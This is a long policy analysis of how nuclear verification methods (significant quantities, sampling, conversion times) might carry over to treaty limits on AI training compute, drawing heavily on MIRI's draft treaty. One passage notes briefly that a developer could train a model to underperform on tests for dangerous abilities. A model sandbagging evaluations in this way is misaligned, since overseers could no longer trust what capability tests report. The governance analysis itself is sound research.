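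A hidden stock of chips would also be hard to find. Centrifuge plants scatter uranium particles, which inspectors can collect to learn how highly a plant has enriched its uranium. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, sees no obvious equivalent for AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests power monitoring as the counterpart, but it is weaker because an electricity reading mainly shows that a building is using a lot of power.

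Training compute combines chips with time:

training compute = chips × operations per second × share of that speed achieved × seconds.

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at a precision that developers often use for training. If 10,000 of them run for 90 days at 40% of full speed, the total is

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

With 1,000 chips, the same training run would take about two and a half years. Chips are therefore more like centrifuges than plutonium, and training compute is like the separative work that centrifuges do. A count of chips shows how quickly a state could train a given system, much as a count of centrifuges helps show its breakout time.

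Compute has a practical advantage over capability because developers have to plan it before they start training. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, notes that developers already estimate compute from a model's design and the amount of data, and that cloud companies bill customers by the chip-hour. But compute is harder to verify afterward. An inspector who doubts a plant's plutonium accounts can measure the plutonium again, but can check a finished training run only through its records. There is also no agreed rule about what to include. Most estimates count only the final run of pre-training, the main stage, while the European Union's AI Act also counts later fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data.

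Testing capability directly would remove the need for a proxy, but evaluators can test a model only after it has been built. If they don't find a dangerous ability, the model may still have it. Small changes in the wording of a question can alter the results, and a developer could train a model to do badly on tests for dangerous abilities.

A single score can also hide large differences between models. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on a general capabilities index. The model led on mathematics but not on software engineering, and a treaty limit based on the index would not reflect that difference.

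These tests are limited because no instrument measures an AI model as objectively as a neutron detector measures a warhead. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example from the INF Treaty, which banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors had to tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, though the two looked identical from outside. They used a neutron detector, because the missiles' warheads gave off different signals.

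### What a stock of chips can do

Eight kilograms of plutonium can be used in a bomb only once, but the 10,000 chips in the example could train four such models a year for as long as they lasted. No one could therefore describe a stock of chips as enough for a fixed number of models, the way governments describe Iran's uranium as enough for about ten bombs. A limit on chips would also have to specify a period, or inspectors would have to monitor what the chips were doing.

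A trained model can also be copied without further training. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), writes that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the top openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training itself leaves copies on many chips and in saved versions. A state that broke the rules and later wanted to comply could not prove that it had deleted every copy, and Barnett calls verified deletion an unsolved problem.

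The IAEA chose to plan around a state's first weapon, and an AI equivalent would almost have to plan around the first prohibited model, because a trained model can be copied. Once the model has been trained, a unit based on training no longer measures how many copies exist or who has them. Inspectors would then have to monitor every group of chips large enough to run the model, which is a much bigger job than monitoring the few groups large enough to train it.

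Most large stocks of chips also have ordinary uses, as does plutonium in civil fuel, and Baker counts dual use among the similarities between the two fields. But to make a bomb, a state has to move nuclear material or change its form, which seals, cameras and repeated measurements can reveal. A data centre can switch from answering customers' questions to training a prohibited model without anyone moving or altering a chip, so an accurate inventory of chips would not reveal the violation.

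MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), requires checks on what chips do as well as where they are. Chips could keep running existing services such as ChatGPT. If inspectors could not be sure enough of what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would verify that they stayed off. That would work technically, but the owner would lose all the income from the chips.

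### How better algorithms erode a fixed amount

The plutonium needed for a device fell by about a third in half a century, judging by the Nagasaki bomb and the US Department of Energy's figure of 4 kg. The training compute needed for a given AI capability probably falls by that much every few months, as developers find better algorithms and data.

Researchers usually estimate the rate by comparing the training compute, release dates and test scores of many models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses about 3× a year, meaning that a developer needs a third as much compute each year to reach the same level. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the rate at about 6×, or about 9× for the most efficient models alone. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10×, with an 80% chance that the true figure is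 between 2× and 50×. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets 60× from a weighted average across capability levels and 16× from the median.

The table applies these rates to a model that needs 10,000 chips today, assuming the same type of chip and the same training time.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Chips needed in two years |
|---|---|---|
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 3× | about 1,100 |
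| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, central estimate | 6× | about 280 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× (2× to 50×) | 100 (2,500 to 4) |
| MIRI, median | 16× | about 40 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 3 |

The smallest numbers are not realistic. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model would need 13 of them just to store its weights, and more to train. But even the moderate estimates differ enough to make a limit hard to set. Assuming 3× a year instead of 10× changes the result by a factor of eleven after two years, which is more than the factor of eight between Cochran and Paine's figure for plutonium and the IAEA's.

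The data are also poor. Companies often keep their training compute secret, models soon reach the top scores on any one test, and developers sometimes tune models to do well on tests without improving them much otherwise. Epoch AI's author concedes that one of the estimates, from the author's own earlier paper, could be up to nine times too fast. "Several times a year" fairly summarizes the evidence, but a treaty would need a more precise figure.

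Some of the measured progress may not help a small, hidden project, because an algorithm that saves a great deal of compute in a large training run can save little in a small one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older type of network. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to 10^23 FLOP gives an advantage of more than 20,000 times. The paper attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to the switch to the transformer and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of data.

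If that is right, much of the apparent progress came from building bigger models, and it might slow down if governments limited compute enough to stop the largest training runs. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the result depends on extrapolating by a factor of 100,000. Epoch AI also notes that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely reason.

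One source of better data is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance for about 3% of the compute. An agreement that kept dangerous models from existing would deprive developers of the stronger models this method requires, so the amount might fall more slowly under a limit than it does now, though nobody has tested this.

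Capability also comes from compute that a limit on pre-training would miss. Fine-tuning and similar methods can improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and sometimes more than a twentyfold increase would, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article for the defence website War on the Rocks, writes that developers can also add capabilities without a new training run by letting a trained model work longer on each problem. Barnett answers that if reaching a dangerous level this way takes a lot of compute, it may be possible only on large clusters that inspectors are already watching.

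Any plausible limit on large general-purpose models would also have missed specialised models such as DeepMind's AlphaFold and the drug-design tool MegaSyn. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took very little compute compared with leading language models. When researchers set MegaSyn to look for toxic molecules, it found tens of thousands in under six hours.

### Revising the amount and testing the models

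Baker recommends lowering the limit regularly to offset erosion. The nuclear record is not encouraging, since the IAEA still uses its main values from the 1970s. If the parties to an AI treaty revised their limit every five years, as often as the NPT's parties hold a review conference, it would be 243 times too high by the end of each period with erosion of 3× a year, and 100,000 times too high at 10×. To keep up, they would have to delegate the revisions to a technical body or agree on a timetable of cuts in advance.

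Another proposal is to define the limit in "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms much as economists adjust prices for inflation. A treaty might then permit 10^25 FLOP at 2023 efficiency. But the parties would have to agree on an index of progress, which would mean settling the disagreement between 3×, 10× and 60×. Every state would have an interest in the answer because it would determine how much computing each could do.

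A limit on compute also cannot be lowered indefinitely, because inspectors would have to watch smaller clusters and eventually gaming hardware. A developer might also divide one training run among several small sites connected over the internet, much as a state might take a little plutonium from each of several plants. Barnett suggests restricting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet companies to look for the traffic that such training produces, but accepts that a skilled adversary might hide it. If one consumer processor were ever enough to train a dangerous model, limits on compute would probably become unworkable.

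Barnett therefore wants governments to restrict research that makes training more efficient, and thinks they could track the relatively few people able to advance the field and interview them regularly. This has no real parallel in the IAEA's safeguards, which monitor nuclear material and don't restrict what physicists study. Tracking researchers would also work less well as AI systems took over the research.

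A more modest reply is to use compute to select which models to test, and have regulators judge those models by the results of capability tests. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends this combination. A planned training run above a compute threshold would trigger reporting and testing. Regulators could set the threshold well below the level that worries them, to allow for later improvements. The threshold could then be rough, as long as it caught the models worth testing and spared most small developers.

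This arrangement works better for a regulator than for a treaty that bans dangerous models outright, because a model that fails its final test already exists and someone may have copied it. Testing during training would help. Baker gives the example of a rule that training must stop if a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks reaches a set level on an objective benchmark. Evaluators would still need a benchmark that both sides trusted, and Barnett doubts that anyone can yet translate test scores into a level of risk.

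### Arguments over counting and capping

Baker's study is the fullest case for using nuclear verification as a precedent. It covers non-proliferation treaties, nuclear arms agreements between Washington and Moscow, and nuclear test bans. Baker finds that the strongest system of each kind had no known major failure, though weaker predecessors failed, most notably by missing secret facilities. He draws "qualified optimism" from this record, provided that governments first develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data. Baker also recommends setting up a limited system early and making it easy to strengthen. The IAEA began with research reactors and expanded from there.

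Baker acknowledges that a well-hidden violation would not appear in the record, and deals only with training on very large numbers of specialised chips. The study also treats verification separately from whether governments would want a treaty. Its nuclear examples are good evidence that rivals can accept intrusive inspections. They are much weaker evidence that a fixed amount would keep its meaning, because nuclear inspectors have never had to work with one that shrank several times a year.

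*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for AI counterparts to 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states. The tool closest to counting SQs is the physical inventory listing, an itemised account of all the nuclear material at a site. Its AI counterpart would be a confidential list of the chips, memory, networking and cooling equipment in a data centre. Krawec considers the idea sound but rates its feasibility as low for now because no central body has the power to demand such lists. The low rating reflects this political and institutional obstacle and does not mean that chips are hard to count.

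Krawec gives voluntary reporting by AI companies a medium rating because they already publish some information about their models. A public database of news, research papers and shipping records gets a high rating because researchers could build one without anyone's permission. The IAEA refreshes a similar database twice a day and uses it to cross-check states' declarations and inspectors' findings. An AI database would at first have no declarations or inspections to check against, so these two early tools would provide less assurance on their own than tools that would take longer to start.

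In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) call it a "category error" to apply "count-and-cap" methods to a general-purpose technology. They write that the same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign "with no inspectable change in inventory". They argue that computing time, model weights, engineers and electricity are unsuited to inspections or ceilings.

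Dodge and Hochberg are right that an inventory could not distinguish the brief from the phishing campaign. But inspectors enforcing a limit on *training* would not need to know what people later did with a model. They would need to distinguish training from other work on the same chips, which is hard. Dodge and Hochberg's alternative, strict American export controls on chips and cloud access, also depends on knowing where the chips are and who is using them. They admit that enforcement has gaps, citing alleged smuggling through Singapore and Chinese organisations that sought restricted chips through cloud services.

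Their political objection would remain even if inspectors had a better unit to count. They expect China to cheat on any treaty while American companies obey it, because American courts would enforce it, and they cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of arms agreements. The record Baker describes partly answers this, since the strongest nuclear verification systems detected the few serious violations that anyone is known to have attempted, but it can't show that China would let inspectors into its data centres.

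Daley thinks some monitoring is worth attempting but warns that better verification also exposes more secrets. He imagines the United States and China declaring every training run above a set size. A rival could use a series of these reports to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments, and could use records of chip failures to work out how reliable a country's computing base is. Each side would therefore restrict what it shared, which would leave more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the treaty would then use that doubt to demand even more access.

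Under New START, an American–Russian treaty, the inspected side draped a soft cover over the objects on top of a missile so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Daley wants a similar method for chips that would reveal little beyond whether a state had complied. Researchers have shown that they can measure and reduce leaks of other information in six narrow tasks, but they have not shown this for a whole inspection system facing a hostile government.

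Daley also doubts that technical work alone can settle how much checking is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Neither number was based on seismology, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests. Daley thinks training compute is a defensible measure for now, though "not a permanent proxy", and wants short joint trials of monitoring methods, with revisions after each trial. Scientists took two decades to do similar work for the later test-ban treaty, which Daley thinks is far too long for AI.

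## Setting an amount, a deadline and detection odds for AI

MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025 is the most explicit proposal for an AI limit. It is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can test a model for that before it exists, so MIRI proposes three measurable limits:

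- Developers would need approval and monitoring for any training run above 10^22 FLOP.
- Nobody could carry out a training run above 10^24 FLOP.
- Nobody could keep a cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s outside a monitored site.

People could keep using existing models, including those trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) condenses the same proposal.

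### Where MIRI's numbers came from

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that "nobody knows" how much training compute a dangerous model would need. Scaling laws are formulas that estimate how a model's errors in predicting text fall as training compute rises. But those errors are hard to translate into real abilities, and the formulas assume that algorithms and data stay the same.

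MIRI therefore started from existing models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. MIRI doesn't consider such models dangerous enough to ban, so it expects that training with the same methods and a third of the compute would be safe. The margin also allows for algorithms improving in the year or two before a treaty could take effect. MIRI calls this a gamble, and argues for caution partly because the best models may already be close to some dangerous abilities.

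The lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP was chosen more with ordinary users in mind. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach it, so hobbyists would not cross it by accident, and models trained at that scale have so far seemed harmless. By monitoring runs between the two thresholds, inspectors would also learn how capable models were becoming for a given amount of compute. Unexpected improvement might mean that someone was developing better algorithms in secret.

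MIRI had several reasons for the 16-chip limit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, more than almost any individual would spend, and would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. MIRI also chose 16 partly because smaller clusters are even harder to find, though it concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor clusters of 16 either. *Article II*, an online version of the treaty's definitions, says in a footnote that 16 is twice the "clearly-safe limit" in the book that the treaty accompanies. MIRI thinks the treaty's technical body might have to lower the limit back to eight.

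The IAEA mixed similar considerations, including cost, when it defended the SQ in 1994. MIRI explains how it weighed them, whereas SAGSI's reasons for choosing 8 kg are still not public. But the SQ began with an estimate of how much nuclear material a working warhead contained. MIRI has no superintelligence to measure, so it can only pick an amount below that of models it considers safe.

The 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's treaty would be a legal cap on training a model, whereas a state can lawfully own hundreds of SQs of plutonium. The treaty's 16-chip limit is closer to the rule that lets states exempt small holdings of nuclear material from safeguards.

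MIRI expects the numbers to change. The head of the technical body could alter a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's Executive Council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. This process could be much faster than the IAEA's, but either government could still block a reduction.

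### Whether 10^24 is too low

The largest training runs have used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times the amount at which MIRI would ban training. One critic calculated that 16 H100s would need nearly 2,000 years to match such a run. Since the largest runs had not caused a catastrophe, the critic suggested allowing unmonitored clusters of about 64 chips. Such a cluster would need about 50 years to match one of those runs, even if algorithms became ten times as efficient.

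MIRI's reply explains the disagreement but doesn't settle it. MIRI said the two sides differed mostly because the critic used today's largest runs as the baseline, while MIRI used 10^24 FLOP. It added that the critic's times should be halved because developers can now train at a lower numerical precision, which makes an H100 about twice as fast.

MIRI's better argument is that algorithms keep improving. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, a 500-fold margin lasts less than three years; if it falls threefold, less than six. But the treaty would also ban research that makes training more efficient. If that ban worked, most of the margin would be unnecessary, and people would lose useful models for little gain in safety. The right amount therefore depends on how well governments could enforce the research ban, and nobody has tried to enforce one.

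Other proposals set limits that differ by up to a factor of a thousand. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four draft agreements that specify an amount. MIRI's would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, another above 10^25, and the remaining two above 10^27.

### Laws that use compute as a trigger

Existing laws use compute thresholds to decide which developers have extra duties, much as *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends. These laws don't prohibit any training. The first such threshold was in an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, which required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in 2025.

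The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The model's developer must then evaluate it and report serious incidents. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with a compute threshold, but the governor vetoed it. A later California law, SB 53, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including the compute used for any fine-tuning.

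| Rule | Training compute | Effect above that amount |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft, lower threshold | 10^22 FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| MIRI's draft, upper threshold | 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Evaluation and reporting duties |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Transparency and reporting duties |
| Two other proposed agreements | 10^27 FLOP | Ban |

MIRI would ban training at a tenth of the amount at which the EU starts asking for evaluations. The gap shows how far governments would have to go to adopt MIRI's limit, but it doesn't prove the limit is wrong, because lawmakers also had to consider what companies and voters would accept. If the threshold is too low, a ban stops people from building harmless models, instead of just creating unnecessary paperwork as an evaluation requirement would.

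### How fast chips could reach the limit

The AI equivalent of the nuclear conversion time is how long a prepared developer would need to reach the prohibited amount of training compute:

t = C/(N × s × u),

where C is the training compute, N is the number of chips, s is the speed of each chip, and u is the share of that speed the developer achieves. At the lower precision, an H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations a second. If the developer achieves half of that, each chip does 10^15 useful operations a second. Sixteen chips then reach MIRI's ban in

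10^24/(16 × 10^15) ≈ 63 million seconds,

or about two years. With 100,000 chips, it takes 10,000 seconds, which is less than three hours.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | MIRI's target for registering such clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | under 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
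| 100 | 28 hours | nearly 4 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

After the treaty takes effect, MIRI aims to have clusters of up to 1,000 chips registered in about the time they would need to reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP. The IAEA chose its timeliness goals in much the same way. This approach fails for the largest clusters, because 100,000 chips could reach the limit eight times on the first day. MIRI's registration targets also conflict with the treaty's text, which gives states 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents.

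Like the IAEA's conversion times, these figures assume that everything else, including the data and code, is ready. They also assume that the work divides perfectly among the chips, which would be unrealistic for such a short run on 100,000 of them. But even if the run took ten times as long, it would finish in little more than a day.

Periodic inspection therefore cannot give timely warning at a large declared site. The IAEA's one-month goal for plutonium metal is three or four times the conversion time. If inspectors visited a site with 100,000 chips once a month, its owner could reach the banned 10^24 FLOP about 250 times between visits. Inspections called after a suspicious event would also be too slow. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any site within 12 hours of landing at an international airport, but about 23,000 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in that time.

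### Continuous monitoring

MIRI wants inspectors to have continuous physical access to the chips at first. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to give written approval before any training run between the two thresholds began. Monitoring devices built into the chips might later replace some of the inspectors, but MIRI expects developing versions secure enough to use against a government to take two to five years.

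*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring chips from outside, using a device on the connection between a data centre and the outside world. The device would record a digital fingerprint of all the traffic and the time it passed. The owner would later have to show that the declared work matched those records. This is a design, and inspectors would still need a quick way to act on the records. If they looked at them only once a month, they would repeat the mistake that Sokolski criticised in the IAEA's use of unattended cameras.

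Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could prevent violations at declared sites by combining cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, devices on the chips, and reruns of declared work. If doubts remained, the inspectors could cut the power to the whole site from a single point. This would give an AI inspectorate an advantage over the IAEA, since switching off a data centre stops the training at once. The shutdown would work only if the host government allowed it.

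### Time to respond

Cochran's objection that diplomacy takes longer than making a bomb's components applies even more strongly to AI. If a government expelled inspectors from a site with 100,000 chips, it could break the limit before other governments had agreed on a statement. MIRI prefers to keep existing chips, monitor them closely and, if necessary, limit how many new ones are made, but it acknowledges that this may leave too little time to respond. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild, but people would lose the AI services they already use.

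A state without a large data centre would take longer. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers how much time the members of an agreement would have if an outside state bought enough chips to catch up with them. That state would need a data centre to run the chips. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, and the shortest planned construction time for a site drawing a gigawatt of power is 12 months.

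The time available could also shrink even if everyone obeyed the rules. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models an agreement in which a leading country and a follower both pause AI development. At the start, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. Because the supply of computing power keeps growing, it would need only 8.6 months after one year of the pause and 5.7 months after two. If the leader took a year to detect the violation and respond, the follower would overtake it.

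The paper concludes that a long pause needs an earlier restart, additional safeguards, or a response deadline that changes with the date. The IAEA has never had to shorten its deadlines in this way, and it has lengthened the one for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium.

### Checking a sample of chips

Inspectors could check declared chips in the same way as cans of plutonium, by measuring a random sample. Baker assumed that a serious violation would take between 10,000 and 100,000 chips for a year, and that the world had 2.5 billion chips, far more than exist today. For a 90% chance of picking at least one of 10,000 chips, the formula used for the cans gives

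2.5 billion × (1 − 0.1^(1/10,000)) ≈ 576,000,

which Baker rounds to 580,000 checks a year. If the violation took 100,000 chips, 58,000 checks would be enough.

Even the larger number is only about one chip in 4,300. Baker estimates that the IAEA examines about 140,000 items a year during inventories and checks 25,000 seals. The AI inspectorate's workload would be between about a third and three and a half times the IAEA's. Interruptions to data centres might cost 0.006% of the world's economic output, compared with 0.002% for nuclear inspections. Baker calls all these estimates very rough.

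The number of checks inspectors need depends heavily on how large a violation has to be. Ten thousand chips running for a year would perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, 300 times the 10^24 FLOP that MIRI would ban. A developer would need only 32 chips to reach 10^24 FLOP in a year. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Epoch AI that there are 20.2 million advanced AI chips in the world. Inspectors would need to check about 4,700 of them to have a 90% chance of finding at least one chip from a group of 10,000, but about 1.4 million to have the same chance with a group of 32.

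There is another problem that cans of plutonium don't have. If a state empties a can, it is still empty when inspectors open it. A chip that took part in a prohibited run last month looks the same as any other. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a way for chips to keep evidence of what they have done:

1. At random moments, software in each chip copies the part of the model in its memory and records a digital fingerprint of the copy.
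2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the fingerprints.
4. The developer provides a transcript that accounts for each fingerprint, and inspectors test whether it is genuine and whether the run obeyed the rules.

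A chip might not have recorded anything useful. Shavit assumes that a chip makes one copy every ten days on average, so a chip used for 30 days has a 1 − e^(−30/10), or about 95%, chance of having made at least one. Allowing for chips that made none raises the number of checks needed by only about 5%. The table shows how many checks a year give a 90% chance of catching a run. Shavit calculated most of the figures, and the row for MIRI's ban uses the same formula.

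| Training compute | Checks a year among 100,000 H100s | Checks a year among 10 million H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^23 FLOP (GPT-3, released in 2020) | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 10^24 FLOP (MIRI's ban) | about 7,600 | about 760,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 60 | 6,020 |

Shavit also estimated the staff needed to catch a run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world, assuming 10 million chips three times as fast as an H100. Inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year. If each could check 1,000 a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. MIRI's limit would require about 2,300 inspectors.

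The scheme is designed to catch a violation within a month of the end of the run. It can be relied on only for runs of at least twice the limit, because a copy made before the developer reached the limit isn't evidence of a violation. Inspectors could deal with this by halving the limit they check for. On 100,000 chips, a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP would take under six hours. About 1,200 of the chips would make a copy in the second half of the run, and inspectors would need to check only about 200 chips at the site for a 90% chance of finding one of them. Those odds might deter a company that feared punishment, but by the time inspectors found the violation, the model would already exist and its owner could have copied it elsewhere.

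The scheme also has unsolved technical problems. Many older chips lack the necessary security features. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knows of no simple way to tell which chips are training a model. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt. If several companies worked together, inspectors would have to treat all their chips as one stock and check many more of them.

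Neither Baker's formula nor Shavit's includes a false-alarm rate. Counting chips has no measurement error like the one in a plutonium balance, but chips can break, and owners can lose records. If one chip in 10,000 had an innocent fault that looked like tampering, 760,000 checks a year would produce about 76 false alarms. An AI inspectorate would need a procedure for investigating them, as the IAEA does.

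### Sites that nobody has declared

Sampling covers only the chips inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten think finding hidden chips is the part of an agreement most likely to fail as the limit falls, because smaller data centres look more like ordinary buildings and use no more power than many businesses. The power figures below are approximate.

| H100-equivalents at a site | Power | Chance of finding it from outside |
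|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | High, and hiding it would be difficult |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Fairly high if nobody is trying to hide it |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Much lower |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Very low |

The 10,000-chip threshold comes largely from one test of software that searched satellite images for data centres. The software found every site above 10 MW and missed the smaller ones, of which there were only four. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that intelligence agencies may do better. They also cannot rule out that a government could deliberately hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

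The number of candidate sites grows quickly as the minimum size falls. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a figure of about 500 data centres above 10 MW, based on an estimate that ranges from 335 to 1,325. An inspectorate could visit all of them, since the IAEA already works at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations. But an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres are above 0.1 MW, and a cluster at MIRI's limit of 16 chips would be smaller still.

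Inspectors could also look for missing chips in sales records. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. That gap limits what inspectors could promise, but like the plutonium missing from the accounts at Tokai, it isn't evidence that anyone has broken a rule. MIRI thinks between 100,000 and a million H100s have probably been smuggled into China.

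Tracking new chips would be easier, because few companies make the most advanced chips and their memory. If inspectors followed every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. MIRI would combine compulsory reporting with sales records, interviews, rewards for handing in chips, and protection for whistleblowers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds documents from companies that supply other data-centre equipment, and checks for hidden rooms at declared sites.

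Small clusters are a particular problem because there could be so many. MIRI's treaty would count chips as one cluster if they were in the same place or networked to work together, and would require governments to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales. These rules would probably stop most private groups, but they would offer less assurance against a government that wanted to break the rules it was supposed to enforce.

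The 16 chips MIRI would allow are far fewer than the 10,000 that outsiders have a good chance of finding. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips, which falls between the two, could reach 10^24 FLOP in 12 days. If governments based the ban only on what they could detect, they might set the limit at what 10,000 chips can do in a year, about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. That is more than half of what the largest training runs have used, and MIRI thinks the best models may already be near some dangerous abilities.

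The IAEA faced a similar choice over plutonium and kept a value that was easier to verify. MIRI considered how easily inspectors could monitor its thresholds but decided to give this little weight. A treaty could instead ban training above 10^24 FLOP and state separately that inspectors aim to find undeclared clusters of 10,000 chips or more. Governments would then know how large a violation could go unnoticed, but they would have to sign knowing that a rival could break the treaty with a cluster too small for inspectors to find.
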